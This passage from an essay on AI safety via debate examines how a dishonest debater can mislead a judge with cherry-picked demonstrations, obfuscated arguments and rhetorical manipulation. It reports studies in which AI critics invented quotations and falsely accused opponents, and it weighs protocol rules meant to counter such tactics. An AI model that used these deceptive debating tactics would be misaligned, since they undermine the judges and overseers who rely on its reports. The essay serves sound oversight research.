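These comparisons overstate the benefit of debate, because the judge chose among ten digits when working alone but only between two in the debates. Irving and colleagues also ran a harder version in which the liar did not have to name a digit in advance and won if the judge picked any wrong one. The honest debater won 74.4% of those games with six pixels and 59.7% with four. Having opposing debaters choose the pixels therefore added about 15 percentage points with six pixels and 12 with four, and the rest of the gain came from making the liar commit to one digit.

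Even so, the judge did better with pixels chosen by opposing debaters than with random ones, although it treated the chosen pixels as random, just as a judge might mistake a hand-picked replay for a random draw. The honest debater could make up for this mistake because some pixels are far more informative than others. For example, a bright pixel where a 1 would be blank is strong evidence against a 1. No single replay is such strong evidence in the scheduling dispute, because the new program might have won any job it wins even if it were slower overall.

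A rule about what debaters may reveal can backfire by blocking an honest rebuttal. Most of the liar's successes involved passing off another digit as an 8 or a 9, such as a 5 as an 8. Irving and colleagues suspect that this happened because the debaters could reveal only bright pixels. To prove that a digit isn't an 8, the honest debater would have to show a dark gap where an 8 has a line, and the rules didn't allow it. People who design a debate should work out what an honest opponent would need to show in reply to each kind of demonstration, and make sure the rules allow it.

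Moving last also helped. In the harder six-pixel game, the honest debater won 81.5% of the time when it made the final move and 67.4% when the liar did. A dishonest debater that moves last would benefit from saving its best demonstration for its final turn, when the opponent can no longer reply.

Irving and colleagues also built a game in which two people debate whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog. They can say anything, but each can reveal only one pixel in the whole debate. If one debater lies about a pixel's colour, the other can reveal that pixel and win, so leaving the claim alone amounts to accepting it. In informal play, Irving and colleagues found lying extremely difficult. One reveal was enough because the honest player could choose the pixel after hearing the lie.

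### Ten jobs each

In the scheduling dispute, the obvious reply to a hand-picked replay is to hand-pick another. Suppose the dishonest debater shows ten jobs that the old program wins, and the honest debater answers with ten that the new program wins. The judge then sees ten wins for each program, even though the new program wins 900 jobs and the old one only 100.

The result is a tie. Whichever program is faster overall, the other still runs faster on 100 jobs, so each debater could have found ten that favor their side. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the judge should remain 80% confident in the new program.

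A tie is much better than no reply. If the judge mistook ten unanswered wins for random draws, it would multiply the odds for the old program by nine for each win and become almost certain of the wrong answer. The honest debater's ten replays each divide those odds by nine, which brings the judge back to 80%. Rebuttal therefore protects even a judge who knows nothing about hand-picking, as long as the honest debater can match every replay.

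But the tie gives the judge no new reason to believe the truth. If the judge had started out 80% confident in the old program, it would still be 80% confident at the end, and would declare the wrong winner even though the honest debater answered everything.

Showing more jobs makes no difference until the dishonest debater runs out of old-program wins, after 100. The judge can't watch 201 replays but doesn't need to, because the honest debater can list 101 jobs that it says the new program wins and challenge its opponent to name a false entry. The dishonest debater knows the archive, so it knows that no entry is false. If it disputes one anyway, the judge replays that job and the new program wins. If the dishonest debater posts its own list of 101 old-program wins, at least one entry must be false, and the honest debater can name it. Either way, the judge watches at most one replay per list.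 As in the cat-or-dog game, the debaters make many claims, and the judge checks only where they disagree.

The honest debater can also ask the judge to consider how the jobs were picked. But this also makes the honest debater's own ten replays worthless, so the judge goes back to its starting opinion. That is enough if the judge already leans towards the truth or has other evidence. Otherwise, the honest debater needs something like the list of 101.

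Some debate formats make it hard to raise the issue. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes debates in which each side made several claims and the opponent had to pick one to dispute. A dishonest debater could make only true claims that were misleading together, which left the honest debater with nothing to dispute. The researchers fixed this by adding a question to every round about which answer the claims supported as a whole, so that an honest debater could choose to argue about that. Debates with demonstrations need a similar rule, because the replay's timing is accurate and only the conclusion the dishonest debater draws from it is wrong.

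Barnes and Christiano also introduced a form of cross-examination that works only with AI debaters. When a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of the debater that the opponent can question later. The copy has no information about where the debate went next. In the scheduling dispute, the honest debater could ask a copy saved before the replay what a loss for the old program would have shown. The copy might lie, but it couldn't tell which lie would be useful later, and the honest debater could quote any contradiction to the judge.

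### Which replies should count

A judge who can hear only a few arguments may end up with a tie if they just count them. Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, looked for a better rule. In their model, five facts each favour one of two answers, and the correct answer is the one that at least three facts favour. Both debaters know all five facts and the judge knows none. One debater, the opener, reveals a fact in its own favour, and the other, the replier, may then reveal one in its own favour. Neither can lie. There are 32 possible combinations of facts, and a good rule gives the wrong verdict in as few of them as possible.

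Treating all replies as equal works very badly. If every reply defeats the opening argument, the replier wins whenever it has at least one fact on its side, and the listener is wrong in 15 of the 32 cases. If no reply does, the opener wins whenever it has at least one fact on its side, and the listener is again wrong in 15. The following rule is wrong in only three cases.

| Opener reveals | Replier wins only by revealing |
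|---|---|
| Fact 1 | Fact 2 |
| Fact 2 | Fact 3 or 5 |
| Fact 3 | Fact 4 |
| Fact 4 | Fact 2 or 5 |
| Fact 5 | Fact 1 or 4 |

Suppose the opener reveals fact 1. If the replier can't answer with fact 2, the listener can infer that fact 2 also favours the opener, and so learns two facts from seeing one. If the replier answers with fact 3 instead, the listener takes this as a sign that the replier didn't have fact 2, even though fact 3 is just as true and important. This rule goes wrong when the only facts favouring the opener are either 1 and 2, 3 and 4, or 1, 3 and 5.

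Glazer and Rubinstein proved that no rule for a single argument and a single reply can do better. Letting one debater reveal two facts, with no reply, produces at least four errors, and having both debaters reveal one fact at the same time produces at least five. So a reply from the opponent helps the listener slightly more than a second argument from the same side, if the listener knows which replies to accept.

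People seem to apply a similar rule without being taught it. Glazer and Rubinstein asked students at Tel Aviv University to imagine a debate about whether education had improved in most of the world's capitals. The opponent had proved that it had got worse in Bangkok, and the student could reply with equally solid proof that it had improved in Mexico City, Manila, Cairo or Brussels. Half of 38 students chose Manila, and no more than 21% chose any other city. When the opponent's example was Amsterdam, 78% of 62 students chose Brussels.

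Students might have thought that neighbouring countries have similar schools, so another question avoided geography. In it, two people disagree about which of two television channels is better, and an expert has written a separate report for each weekday. One person quotes Tuesday's report, and the other can answer with Wednesday's or Thursday's. About 69% of 58 students chose Wednesday's.

*A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate*, a later paper by Glazer and Rubinstein, describes a survey question about a band. One friend praises the musician on the far left, and about 66% of students thought it more persuasive to reply by criticising the musician next to him than the one fourth from the left. Glazer and Rubinstein suggest that listeners take a distant reply as an admission that the speaker had no closer one. The surveys were small, though, and asked students which reply they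 would choose, not whether it changed anyone's mind.

A dishonest debater can exploit this habit. If the old program wins every payroll job, the dishonest debater can replay one of those, and the honest debater will have to answer with another kind of job. The judge may take this as a sign of weakness, even though the honest debater is right about the archive as a whole. The debaters should therefore agree on which replies count as close before anyone picks a job, and their criteria should not depend on which program is likely to win.

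With a rule like that, hand-picked replays can settle the scheduling dispute. Suppose the judge numbers the jobs in random order before the debate and announces that a debater can answer a replay only with one of the next four jobs on the list. If the dishonest debater shows job 417, the honest debater wins by showing that the new program won any of jobs 418 to 421. The dishonest debater is safe only if it can find five jobs in a row that the old program won. If the old program won 100 of 1,000 jobs, the chance that the list contains such a run is below 1%. If the old program really were faster, there would be hundreds of such runs. The judge watches at most two replays and learns much more from them than from the twenty in the tie.

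### When the opponent can't find the flaw

The list of 101 jobs worked because the honest debater knew the result of every job. Suppose it knows only that the new program won 900 jobs in total, and the dishonest debater posts 101 supposed wins for the old program. The honest debater knows that at least one entry is false but not which one. If only one is false, the judge has a 1 in 101 chance of exposing it by replaying an entry chosen at random.

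Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but the argument for it is long and contains only a few errors, and neither debater knows where they are. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being false. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is entirely correct, so the judge has trouble telling the two situations apart.

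Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration concerns RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of smaller ones. The honest debater runs a test that proves the number has factors, without finding them. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factors below X and none above it. At least one of those claims must be false, but an honest debater who could reliably say which one could also factor RSA-2048. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would cause trouble in a real debate, because the two arguments look so different.

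Barnes and Christiano's debates about physics puzzles were harder to resolve. To build an obfuscated argument, a debater looks for a claim that an honest debater might plausibly make, that is probably true if the debater's answer is right, and that has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater asserts the claim and repeats the process until it has probably made several false claims that it can use to defend a wrong answer, though it doesn't know which claims are false. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a debater could do this for every physics question they were studying.

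Length did not distinguish these arguments from honest ones. The researchers wrote out two honest arguments for comparison, and each had reached about 30 steps with less than half of it filled in. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step to favour the honest side on it, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

An error is hard to hide in a single replay, but many demonstrations involve more preparation. Suppose the dishonest debater presents a benchmark showing that the old program is faster after fifty corrections for the time of day, the load on the machines and so on. The judge can verify that the final calculation gives the promised result. The honest debater may be certain that the result is wrong but unable to say which correction caused the error. Its best reply may be a simpler check that needs no corrections.

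*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* offers a more general answer, which lets the opponent win without finding the error. Alice breaks her claim into smaller claims and says which are true. If Bob, her opponent, can show that a few mistakes in the smaller claims would overturn her conclusion, she loses immediately. Otherwise he picks one of the smaller claims at random, and they debate that.

In the paper's example, Alice argues that most of the published research on a question supports her. If she says that two thirds of the papers support her when most don't, she must have misreported at least one sixth of all the papers. That is at least a quarter of those she cited, so if Bob checks one of them at random, he has at least a 25% chance of finding a false claim. If she says that 50 papers out of 99 support her, a single false claim could change the majority. Bob would have to check all 50 to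 be sure of catching it, but the rules let him object instead.

The same rules defeat the false list of 101 jobs. One wrong entry would invalidate it, so the honest debater can object without knowing which entry is wrong. The dishonest debater then has to list 900 wins for the old program. At least 800 of those are false, so one replay chosen at random has at least an eight in nine chance of exposing the list. A list of 900 genuine wins would pass any replay.

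How easily errors can overturn an argument depends on its fractional block sensitivity, written ρ. It is 4 in the example with two thirds of the papers, and Bob's chance of picking a false claim is at least 1/ρ each time. If the smaller claims have to be broken down further, through d levels in all, then

P(Bob exposes a false claim) ≥ 1/ρᵈ

With ρ at 4 and three levels, each debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a false claim, so about 190 debates would expose it 95% of the time. If each claim were broken into 99 smaller ones, checking everything would mean checking about 970,000 claims. The paper also proves that no protocol that treats human judgment as a black box, asking for verdicts without knowing how people reach them, can do substantially better on this kind of problem.

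The drawback is that some true answers can't win. If an argument needs every one of its steps to be correct, ρ equals the number of steps, and a long argument of that kind loses even when it contains no errors. An honest debater whose only proof is such an argument would have to find one that depends less on each step. The guarantee also assumes that the judge decides correctly once the debate reaches a claim simple enough to check.

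Sampling also fails to expose hand-picking. If the dishonest debater lists ten jobs that the old program really did win, replaying any of them will confirm the win. The judge has to insist from the beginning that the list cover the whole archive. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* mentions a similar danger in its opening example, where an AI system doing social science could calculate hundreds of statistics for different groups and then analyse only the most surprising one.

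### How judges respond to replies

The experiments below tested how rebuttal affects judges, but they used arguments in words, with no demonstrations. Their results are therefore indirect evidence about how a judge would treat a disputed check.

In experiments by Carro and colleagues, people's accuracy rose by 16 percentage points after debates in which each side made three statements of up to 100 words, but not after one-sided consultancies. An honest debater who can reply to a demonstration should therefore do better than one who can't, but many judges will still get the answer wrong.

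People's confidence after a debate was a useful guide to whether they were right. Across the debates and group discussions, 61.3% of all judgments were correct, compared with 74.0% of those made with at least 75% confidence. Demonstrations could make confidence a less reliable guide. Ranney and Clark's students lost confidence in their own knowledge after seeing misleading figures, and a judge who has just mispredicted a replay may be unsure for reasons unrelated to the strength of the arguments.

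Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues also instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to begin with either a true or a false belief about the topic. Debate then raised accuracy from 91.4% to 93.4% when the belief was true and lowered it from 13.1% to 8.1% when it was false. Hearing both sides seems to have let each judge find support for what it already thought. These judges are all 2025 models, so the results are weak evidence about the best current ones, but they are still a reason not to assume that an AI judge will abandon a wrong answer because the honest debater has replied to every point. A failed prediction might be harder for the judge to explain away, but nobody has tested that here.

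How a debater presents its case can also shift verdicts while an opponent is arguing back. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 369 human judges each read one debate between AI systems about who was guilty in a short detective story. Both sides had to stick to the facts of the story. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to add jargon, length, logical fallacies or repeated appeals to information from the start of the debate. They rewrote the side accusing the real culprit as often as the side accusing an innocent suspect. Judges shifted towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own.

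This is weaker evidence against rebuttal than it seems. Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's speeches but left the other side's unchanged, so the opponent still answered the original arguments and never pointed out a fallacy or explained the jargon. The researchers also kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one of six AI judges towards the rewritten side and none away from it, so the techniques in those rewrites were more effective than average. The 8.6 points measure what a manipulative debater gains when its opponent does not challenge the manipulation. For demonstrations, the equivalent would be a hand-picked replay that the honest debater never challenges.

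Judges seem to do better when they notice a manipulation. The 88 people who correctly identified the side the researchers had rewritten chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other participants. This suggests that an opponent could win votes by pointing out a manipulation. But Liu and colleagues asked about bias only after the verdict, and people may be more willing to call a side biased once they have decided against it.

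Judges who mentioned physical evidence when explaining their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who focused on things like motive and opportunity. This is encouraging for debates with checks, although careful judges may have been more likely to look at physical evidence. The result also depended on stories in which the evidence pointed to the culprit. A hand-picked replay is also physical evidence, and a judge who trusts it for that reason will be misled.

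*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports debates in which one model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a logic puzzle and a second model, the critic, agreed or disagreed with it. In some versions, both models then made two further speeches, while in others the judge saw only the solution and the critic's first response. Full debate improved the judge's verdicts over consultancy for three of five pairs of models, by between 7 and 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. Removing the later speeches made no measurable difference, and for those three pairs the judge reached the same verdict with or without them in 94% to 99% of cases.

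One good reply was usually enough when the judge could already see everything in dispute. The critic's first response was itself a reply to the solution, so this doesn't mean that rebuttal is useless. Each new demonstration gives the judge something new to consider, so it is safer to allow a reply after each one, including the last.

The critics in these debates also came closest to using demonstrations. Some named an input on which the proposed program would fail, or an example that the proposed puzzle solution didn't fit, and the judge could work through it. For the three pairs that benefited from debate, reviewers found that the judge had done its own checking in at least 91% of the correct verdicts they examined from full debates. Debate didn't help the other two pairs, whose critics were about as good as their judges at telling right answers from wrong ones. In one of those pairs, the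 judge's rate of checking fell from 82% in consultancy to 31% once a critic joined, and it summarised what the two models had said instead of testing it. A judge like that could repeat a dishonest debater's account of a replay and the honest debater's objection without checking either.

A further reply can matter more when the judge is weak. Kenton and colleagues handicapped their AI judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words. With this judge, letting the solver reply to the critic made training noticeably more reliable, and the solver became almost as accurate as it did when trained with the normal judge and no reply. The extra turn brought no benefit with the normal judge. A judge who can't work out what a replay shows is therefore likely to benefit most from hearing the debaters argue about it.

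The extra turn did not make the debaters more honest. Critics facing the weak judge invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem. Solvers who were allowed to answer used bold type, capital letters and accusations, although the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when they could answer. A dishonest debater can attack an honest demonstration in the same way, for instance by falsely claiming that the clock was wrong or that the honest debater had agreed to a different test. The judge can check a quotation against the transcript, but it may need another replay to check a claim about the clock.

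A debater who knows the truth may still fail to persuade the judge of it. Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to train a critic in two ways. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones accurately, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the true verdict. They suspect that the judge was hard to persuade or that its verdicts were too noisy to learn from. An honest debater in that position might do better to offer a check than another argument, as long as the judge trusts the check.

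Debates with demonstrations will probably need word limits like those that Kenton and colleagues used to stop critics from winning by length. But they point out that such limits can stop a critic from explaining a subtle error properly. A critic can explain hand-picking in 17 words: "The old program wins 100 jobs even if it is slower, and my opponent picked this one." Explaining what is wrong with a benchmark that has fifty corrections could take far more than 150 words.

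## Choosing rules for which checks may be run

An opponent may need more words to explain what is wrong with a demonstration than the judge will read. The debate's designer can exclude some of these demonstrations by limiting which checks the debaters may run. The table shows how well five possible rules would stop each kind of deception.

| Rule | Unrepresentative check | Irrelevant surprise | Misdirection |
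|---|---|---|---|
| Draw checks at random from an agreed pool | Yes, if the pool is fair | No | Stops steered choices |
| Disclose the pool and every check tried | Partly | No | Exposes filtered lists |
| Cap the number of checks | Rarely | No | Reduces clutter |
| Agree the check and its meaning beforehand | Only if the opponent knows the pool | Yes | Mostly |
| Let the judge or the opponent choose | Partly | No | Only if the whole pool is open to choice |

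### Drawing jobs at random

In the scheduling dispute, the judge could replay one job drawn at random from the archive. The faster program wins 900 of the 1,000 jobs, so a judge who sides with the winner of the replay will be right 90% of the time. With five random jobs, siding with the majority is right more often:

P(faster program wins at least 3 of 5) = 10(0.9)³(0.1)² + 5(0.9)⁴(0.1) + (0.9)⁵ ≈ 0.991

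That is about 99.1%, and the honest debater doesn't have to say a word.

The score matters as well as the winner. Each win multiplies the odds by nine and each loss divides them by nine, so a 3–2 result has a likelihood ratio of only nine, the same as one win, while a 5–0 result has a ratio of 59,049. The judge can save time by drawing jobs until one program leads by three, which gives the right answer 99.9% of the time and takes 3.7 replays on average.

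The judge has to fix the stopping rule in advance. If the dishonest debater can decide when to stop, it will stop the first time the old program is ahead. This eventually happens in 11% of debates, whereas the old program wins a fixed set of five replays in only 0.9%. The debater may also ask for a redraw, perhaps claiming that the chosen job's record is damaged. Allowing it one redraw cuts the accuracy of a single replay from 90% to 81%, because the new program has to win twice in a row.

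The draw itself is easy to protect. After numbering the jobs, the judge asks each debater for a sealed number from 0 to 999, adds the two numbers and uses the last three digits of the sum to pick the job. If either debater chose its number at random, the result is random too.

The pool of jobs is harder to protect. For example, the dishonest debater might persuade the judge to exclude some jobs because their records are "incomplete", when the new program wins on every excluded job.

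| Jobs left out | New program's wins in the pool | Right after one random job | Right after a majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 of 1,000 | 90% | 99.1% |
| 500 | 400 of 500 | 80% | 94.2% |
| 800 | 100 of 200 | 50% | 50% |
| 850 | 50 of 150 | 33% | 21% |

In the last row, more replays make the judge more likely to be wrong, because they measure the wrong pool more precisely. Few judges would agree to drop 850 jobs, but this archive is unusually one-sided. If the new program had won 550 jobs and the old one 450, leaving out 101 of the new program's wins would reverse the majority. Even if the judge drew from the full archive, a majority of five replays would then be right only 59% of the time.

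It is better to take the pool directly from the question, which here means all 1,000 jobs, than to let each debater nominate half of it. Each debater would nominate jobs that its own program wins, so a job drawn at random would be equally likely to favor either program. If the question doesn't supply a pool and the designers assign the sides, they can have the debaters agree on a pool before either knows which answer it will defend, so that neither has a reason to skew it toward one answer.

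Random draws also make no use of what the debaters know. In the image game that Irving and colleagues ran, the judge did better with pixels chosen by opposing debaters than with random ones, partly because some pixels were much more informative than others. Random selection works well in the scheduling dispute because most jobs support the right answer, but it would work badly if only a few did. A random draw also doesn't make a check relevant. The judge could draw 50 empty jobs at random, time them all accurately and learn nothing about speed on the archive.

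### Limiting what a debater can choose from

A designer can also let debaters choose their checks from a smaller set. In *The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure*, Fishman and Hagerty (1990) studied an informed party who can disclose only part of its information. They showed that, under certain circumstances, restricting which parts it may choose makes the disclosure more informative and leads to better decisions.

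The circumstances matter because a larger choice makes good results less impressive and bad ones more damning, as in an oral exam where the candidate picks the questions. Fishman and Hagerty studied the case where each result can come out only two ways and the sender discloses one result. According to *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026), Fishman and Hagerty showed that the receiver's information need not fall steadily as the sender's choice grows, and gave conditions under which it eventually falls to zero.

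Farina and colleagues tested an extended version of this theory on 414 students at Columbia and New York University. A computer picked a red or a yellow urn with equal probability and drew balls from it, each marked with a letter from A to D. In the red urn, 45% of the balls were marked A and 10% were marked D, and in the yellow urn these percentages were swapped. A sender saw the urn's colour and all the balls drawn, and could show some of them to a receiver, who then estimated the probability that the urn was red. The sender earned more for a higher estimate, whatever the urn's true colour. Both players knew how many balls the computer had drawn.

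The table gives the correlation between the urn's true colour and the receivers' estimates. A correlation of 1 would mean the receivers always knew the colour, and 0 would mean they learned nothing.

| Balls drawn | Most the sender could show | Predicted correlation | Actual correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
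| 10 | 3 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| 50 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.15 |

When senders could show three balls, having 10 to choose from did no harm, but having 50 left receivers with very little information. Receivers became more sceptical as senders had more balls to choose from, but not sceptical enough. Their estimates were too high in all six versions, by 5 to 12 points out of 100.

When senders could show only one ball, having many balls to choose from hurt receivers less than the theory predicts. Farina and colleagues attribute this to a minority of senders who seemed unwilling to deceive. When the urn was yellow, these senders held back the balls that would have suggested red. A debater trained to win would not hold back misleading evidence, so the predicted 0.06 is probably a better guide to AI debates than the observed 0.23.

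Capping how many checks a debater may *try* can help the judge, because it usually leaves the debater fewer results to pick from. A cap on how many it may *show* can hurt, since the debater still has as many to pick from and the judge sees less evidence. With 10 balls drawn, cutting the number shown from three to one lowered the correlation from 0.62 to 0.26. With 50 drawn, showing three was no better than showing one, so a slightly looser cap won't help the judge when the debater has a very large pool to pick from.

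Neither cap helps much in the scheduling dispute, because both debaters already know the result of every job. The dishonest debater needs only one try to find a win for the old program, so a complete log of its tries would show a single replay and nothing suspicious. The judge learns more from a statement of what each debater knew about the pool when it chose. Logs and caps on tries are useful only when debaters don't know the results in advance and can't run checks anywhere else. A debater can also get around a log by filling it with thousands of trivial runs, and around a cap by packing fifty replays into one "check".

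A cap on the number of checks shown is still worth having to save the judge's time, if it applies equally to both sides and always allows a reply.

Requiring debaters to show a minimum number of checks achieves little. Senders with 10 or 50 balls already showed at least 95% of the number allowed, and they chose the most favourable balls. When the computer drew only one ball, senders could mislead only by hiding it. Even then, Farina and colleagues found in a simulation that compulsory disclosure would raise the correlation from 0.32 to at most 0.34.

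They also suggest having senders compress their information into a standard summary, like a nutrition label. In the scheduling dispute, the summary would be the full count of 900 wins to 100. The judge needs a way to check the summary, and the honest debater can provide one by challenging a false entry in its opponent's list of wins.

### Why an honest debater might want limits

A judge who knows that demonstrations can be hand-picked may start ignoring good ones along with bad ones. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026) shows how harmful this suspicion can be, even when it is entirely reasonable. In the paper's model, a proposer privately sees a set of workable policies and proposes one. A responder can approve it or keep the status quo.

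The main example has eight policies. Each has a value x, drawn at random from an exponential distribution with an average of 1. If the responder approves the policy, the proposer gains x and the responder gains 2 − x, so a policy with x above 2 helps the proposer and harms the responder. About 86% of policies help both, so a responder offered one at random should approve it. But the highest of eight values averages 2.72, so a responder who is always offered the proposer's favourite would lose on average by approving it.

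A quarter of the time, the responder can evaluate the proposal, and it approves only if the proposal is good for both players. The rest of the time it has to decide blind. If it always approved blind, the proposer would put forward its favourite too often. If it never approved blind, the proposer would have to stick to policies that an informed responder would accept, so blind approval would be worthwhile. In equilibrium, the responder approves blind about 17% of the time.

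The proposer then puts forward a policy that is good for both sides in about 84% of cases, but the responder accepts only 34% of proposals:

0.25 × 0.84 + 0.75 × 0.17 ≈ 0.34

Both sides do better if someone draws one of the eight policies at random instead of letting the proposer choose. The blind responder then trusts what it sees and always approves. The proposer's average gain rises from 0.58 to 0.90 and the responder's from 0.10 to 1.03.

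An honest debater can be in much the same position as the proposer. It may have found an excellent check, but the judge can't distinguish it from a skillfully cherry-picked one and so gives it little weight. If the debater offers a random draw instead, it gives up its best check, but the judge takes the result seriously.

The analogy has limits. Ali and colleagues assume that a random policy is good for the responder on average, but a judge may learn almost nothing from a random check. Their responder decides whether to adopt the proposed policy, whereas a judge uses a check to answer some other question. Their proposer, unlike a debater, has no rival who could point out a bad policy. Most importantly, random selection benefits their proposer and responder, who correspond to the honest debater and the judge, but it hurts the dishonest debater, who will object. So the designers have to impose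 random draws rather than rely on both debaters to volunteer for them.

Ali and colleagues also used the model to study shortlists, where the proposer has to offer several policies and the responder picks one. In their example with eight policies, a shortlist of two makes things worse. The proposer can include one good policy to satisfy an informed responder and one that benefits only the proposer. A blind responder would have to pick between them at random, so it refuses both. When the set of policies is very large, the shortlist has to include about 37% of them before a blind responder will accept. That figure depends on the payoffs in the example, but a debater's list of 20 jobs from an archive of 1,000 covers only 2%.

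### Agreeing on the test beforehand

The most direct way to keep a surprising but irrelevant result from counting is to make the debaters say what a result would mean before anyone sees it. Recording both debaters' predictions does part of this. A fuller agreement would also settle which pool to draw from, how to choose from it, what to measure and what score counts as a win.

People who test psychics have long used agreements like this because they expect some claimants to be skilled at misdirection. The magician James Randi set up a foundation that offered a million dollars for "any psychic, supernatural, or paranormal ability" (James Randi Educational Foundation, *Application for Status of Claimant*, 2011). An earlier version of Randi's rules, reproduced in the Mega Society's *The Psychic Challenge*, required that all parties agree on the rules in advance and that the result be self-evident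 to any observer, so that nobody needed to judge it. Plait writes in *Tales of the Million Dollar Challenge* that the foundation negotiated each protocol until both sides were satisfied.

The Psi Encyclopedia's *The One Million Dollar Paranormal Challenge* describes a 2008 test of Derek Ogilvie, who claimed to read babies' minds. A baby picked a numbered ball out of a bag, and the number determined which object the baby would hold. Ogilvie sat in a soundproof room and had to name the object. He did no better than chance. The random draw stopped anyone from choosing convenient objects, the room cut Ogilvie off from clues, and the scoring required no interpretation. Dropping any one of these safeguards would have left a way to manipulate the result.

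Agreeing on the protocol beforehand also makes failure hard to explain away. In 2012 the foundation tested Andrew Needles, who claimed to have invented a "power bracelet" that really worked. According to The NESS (2013), a sceptics' site, he had accepted the protocol as completely fair and expected to succeed, but he scored at about chance level. A dishonest debater who signs a similar agreement can't credibly dismiss a failed replay as a warm-up.

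Randi had also shown the effect of looser conditions. From 1979, two teenage magicians working with him convinced researchers at a psychical research laboratory in the United States that they had unusual powers. The researchers watched carefully, but the performers had too much influence over the conditions. Their results fell sharply once the laboratory tightened its procedures.

A party that expects to lose can avoid agreeing to any test. The psychic Sylvia Browne accepted Randi's challenge, and the foundation's website counted the days as she delayed. She died in 2013 without taking the test. In a debate, the dishonest debater could object to one protocol after another until time ran out. The designers can prevent this by setting a deadline and a default test, such as five random jobs from the whole archive, so that stalling leads to the test the dishonest debater most wants to avoid.

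A debater may also try to change the terms later. The Center for Inquiry's *Terms and Conditions 2023* (2023) for its paranormal challenge allows no demonstration until everyone has signed the protocol, and no changes after that unless all parties agree.

Strict tests of this kind can miss small effects. The NESS concedes that Randi's challenge was designed for dramatic claims, not subtle ones, which might take hundreds of hours to detect. The scheduling dispute has the same problem when the programs are closely matched. If the new program won only 550 of 1,000 jobs instead of 900, the judge would need several hundred random replays, rather than five, to be equally sure of the answer. A judge who still runs only five should treat a win for the old program as weak evidence, even if the debaters formally agreed to the test.

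Scientists have a similar practice called preregistration. Researchers register their hypothesis, method and planned analysis before they collect or examine the data. This makes it harder to try twenty analyses and report only the one that worked. Researchers can still cheat by registering several plans and mentioning only the successful one, or by writing a plan so vague that almost any result fits it.

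Preregistration works because the researchers don't yet know the results. The dishonest debater already knows them, so it could cherry-pick job 417, register it a week in advance, and correctly predict that the old program will win.

Adversarial collaboration deals with this better. Researchers who disagree design a study together and agree in advance which results would count for each side. The research that Bowes reported on political rigidity used both practices. In a debate, the honest debater would see "job 417" in the draft protocol and refuse it. This only works if the honest debater knows the pool as well as its opponent does. If it doesn't know which folder the old program does well in, it may agree in good faith to a test on that folder.

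### How courts decide which experiments to allow

American courts have long required a side that stages an experiment for a jury to show that the experiment's conditions were substantially similar to those of the event in dispute. In *United States v. Wanoskia*, the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied the same standard to a courtroom demonstration.

The Eighth Circuit's *McKnight v. Johnson Controls, Inc.* (1994) shows what the rule is for. A car battery had exploded and blinded a 16-year-old in one eye, and the question was whether the battery was defective when it left the factory. The boy's expert tested a battery of the same make and type to see whether gas could leak out. But he drained its fluid, plugged the holes in its vent caps, and pumped in helium at up to five pounds per square inch. The battery that exploded had been full of fluid, with open vents and zero internal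 pressure. The manufacturer presented evidence that the fluid helped seal the battery, and the added pressure made the casing bulge like a balloon, which could have caused the leaks the expert detected.

The appeals court decided that the trial judge should not have allowed the leak test, though it upheld the $1.2 million verdict. The test accurately showed that gas leaked from the battery under the conditions tested, but those were not the conditions the jury needed to know about. A debater could mislead a judge in the same way by replaying a job on an idle machine when the archived jobs had all run on busy ones.

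The rule has an exception for experiments that only illustrate a scientific principle, and lawyers can exploit it. In the Tenth Circuit's *Gilbert v. Cosco Incorporated* (1993), a baby died after a car left the road and bounced down an embankment. The maker of the child seat showed the jury films of the seat on a test sled. The tests used a heavier dummy and one frontal impact, while the parents said the car had taken several impacts from below. The appeals court allowed the films because they illustrated the principles behind an expert's opinion. But the expert also told the jury that the tests used a seat from the same make of car because "we're looking at what happened in the accident".

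In the battery case, the boy's lawyers also said that their tests only illustrated principles, but the Eighth Circuit rejected the argument. The court said that the more closely an experiment resembles the disputed event, the more similar its conditions have to be. The reasoning is that jurors will treat a test that looks like the accident as a reconstruction, whatever the lawyers call it. Likewise, calling a replay "only an illustration" won't undo its effect on a judge who has just mispredicted it.

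Rule 107 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which took effect in December 2024, covers aids meant only to help a jury understand a case, such as diagrams and computer simulations. Under the text in *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence*, a court may allow an aid unless the danger that it will mislead, confuse or prejudice the jury substantially outweighs its usefulness. The aid is not evidence, and jurors can't normally take it with them when they deliberate. The committee that drafted the rule worried that an aid might distort or oversimplify the evidence, or be mistaken for proof of a disputed event. It noted that the other side may have too little time to analyse an aid presented without warning, but it let each judge decide whether to require advance notice.

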